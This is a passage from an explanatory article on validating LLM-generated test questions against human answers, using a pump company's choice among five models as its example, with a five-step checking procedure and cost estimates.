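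The pump company could use the same idea to test its judge model. It could take 50 correct answers, have another model change a torque value or omit a safety step in each, and check whether the judge detects the errors. This can reveal a bad judge, but not whether the generated questions rank the five candidates correctly.

### A checking procedure

If a test will decide a purchase, the company needs a sample of real questions with human answers. About 200 questions is a practical starting point. Before looking at any results, the company should decide what level of agreement it will accept, as Bommarito did for SHELF. It can then check the generated test in five steps.

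1. Check the labels against the text. Two engineers independently answer 100 randomly chosen generated questions from the manuals, without seeing the generated answers. They then compare their answers with the generated ones and note every question that is unclear or has several correct answers. A much smaller sample isn't enough, since even a perfect result on 16 items, like the one Gill and colleagues got for DROP, is compatible with a fault rate of up to 17%.

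2. Test each level separately. The company should compare the human and generated rankings for finding the right page, and again for answering when every model receives the correct page. If it also wants to analyse complaints, it needs one comparison for the list of complaints and another for assigning them to customers.

3. Resample the panel and the questions. If the company leaves out one model at a time from the earlier table of five, tau ranges from 0.67 without A or D to 0 without E. The company should also redraw the questions at random many times, with repetition, and see how often the order changes. Questions from the same manual page should stay together.

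4. Hold out new models. Whoever develops the prompts and filters should not see the results of at least two models until the test is finished. With five models, seven of the ten pairs then include a model that couldn't have influenced the test. When a new candidate appears, it should answer both the generated questions and the inbox questions before the company relies on its place in the generated ranking.

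5. Compare with human-to-human agreement. The company can split the 200 inbox questions into random halves, compare 100 generated questions with each half, and repeat this with many different splits. If even the human halves agree only at a tau of about 0.30, the sample is too small or the models are too similar to judge the generated test.

Agreement among human annotators also needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. In MIMDE, all three annotators agreed on 81% of the decisions about whether an answer contained a particular insight. Chance alone would produce full agreement about 60% of the time, because the majority marked the insight as absent in 84% of cases.

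At the rates assumed earlier, answering 200 inbox questions costs $2,000. Having two engineers check 100 generated questions adds about $600, if they each spend three minutes per question. A properly checked generated test needs both, so it would cost the company more than a human benchmark of 200 questions. Generation saves money only if the company needs far more than 200 questions, or needs new ones whenever a manual changes.
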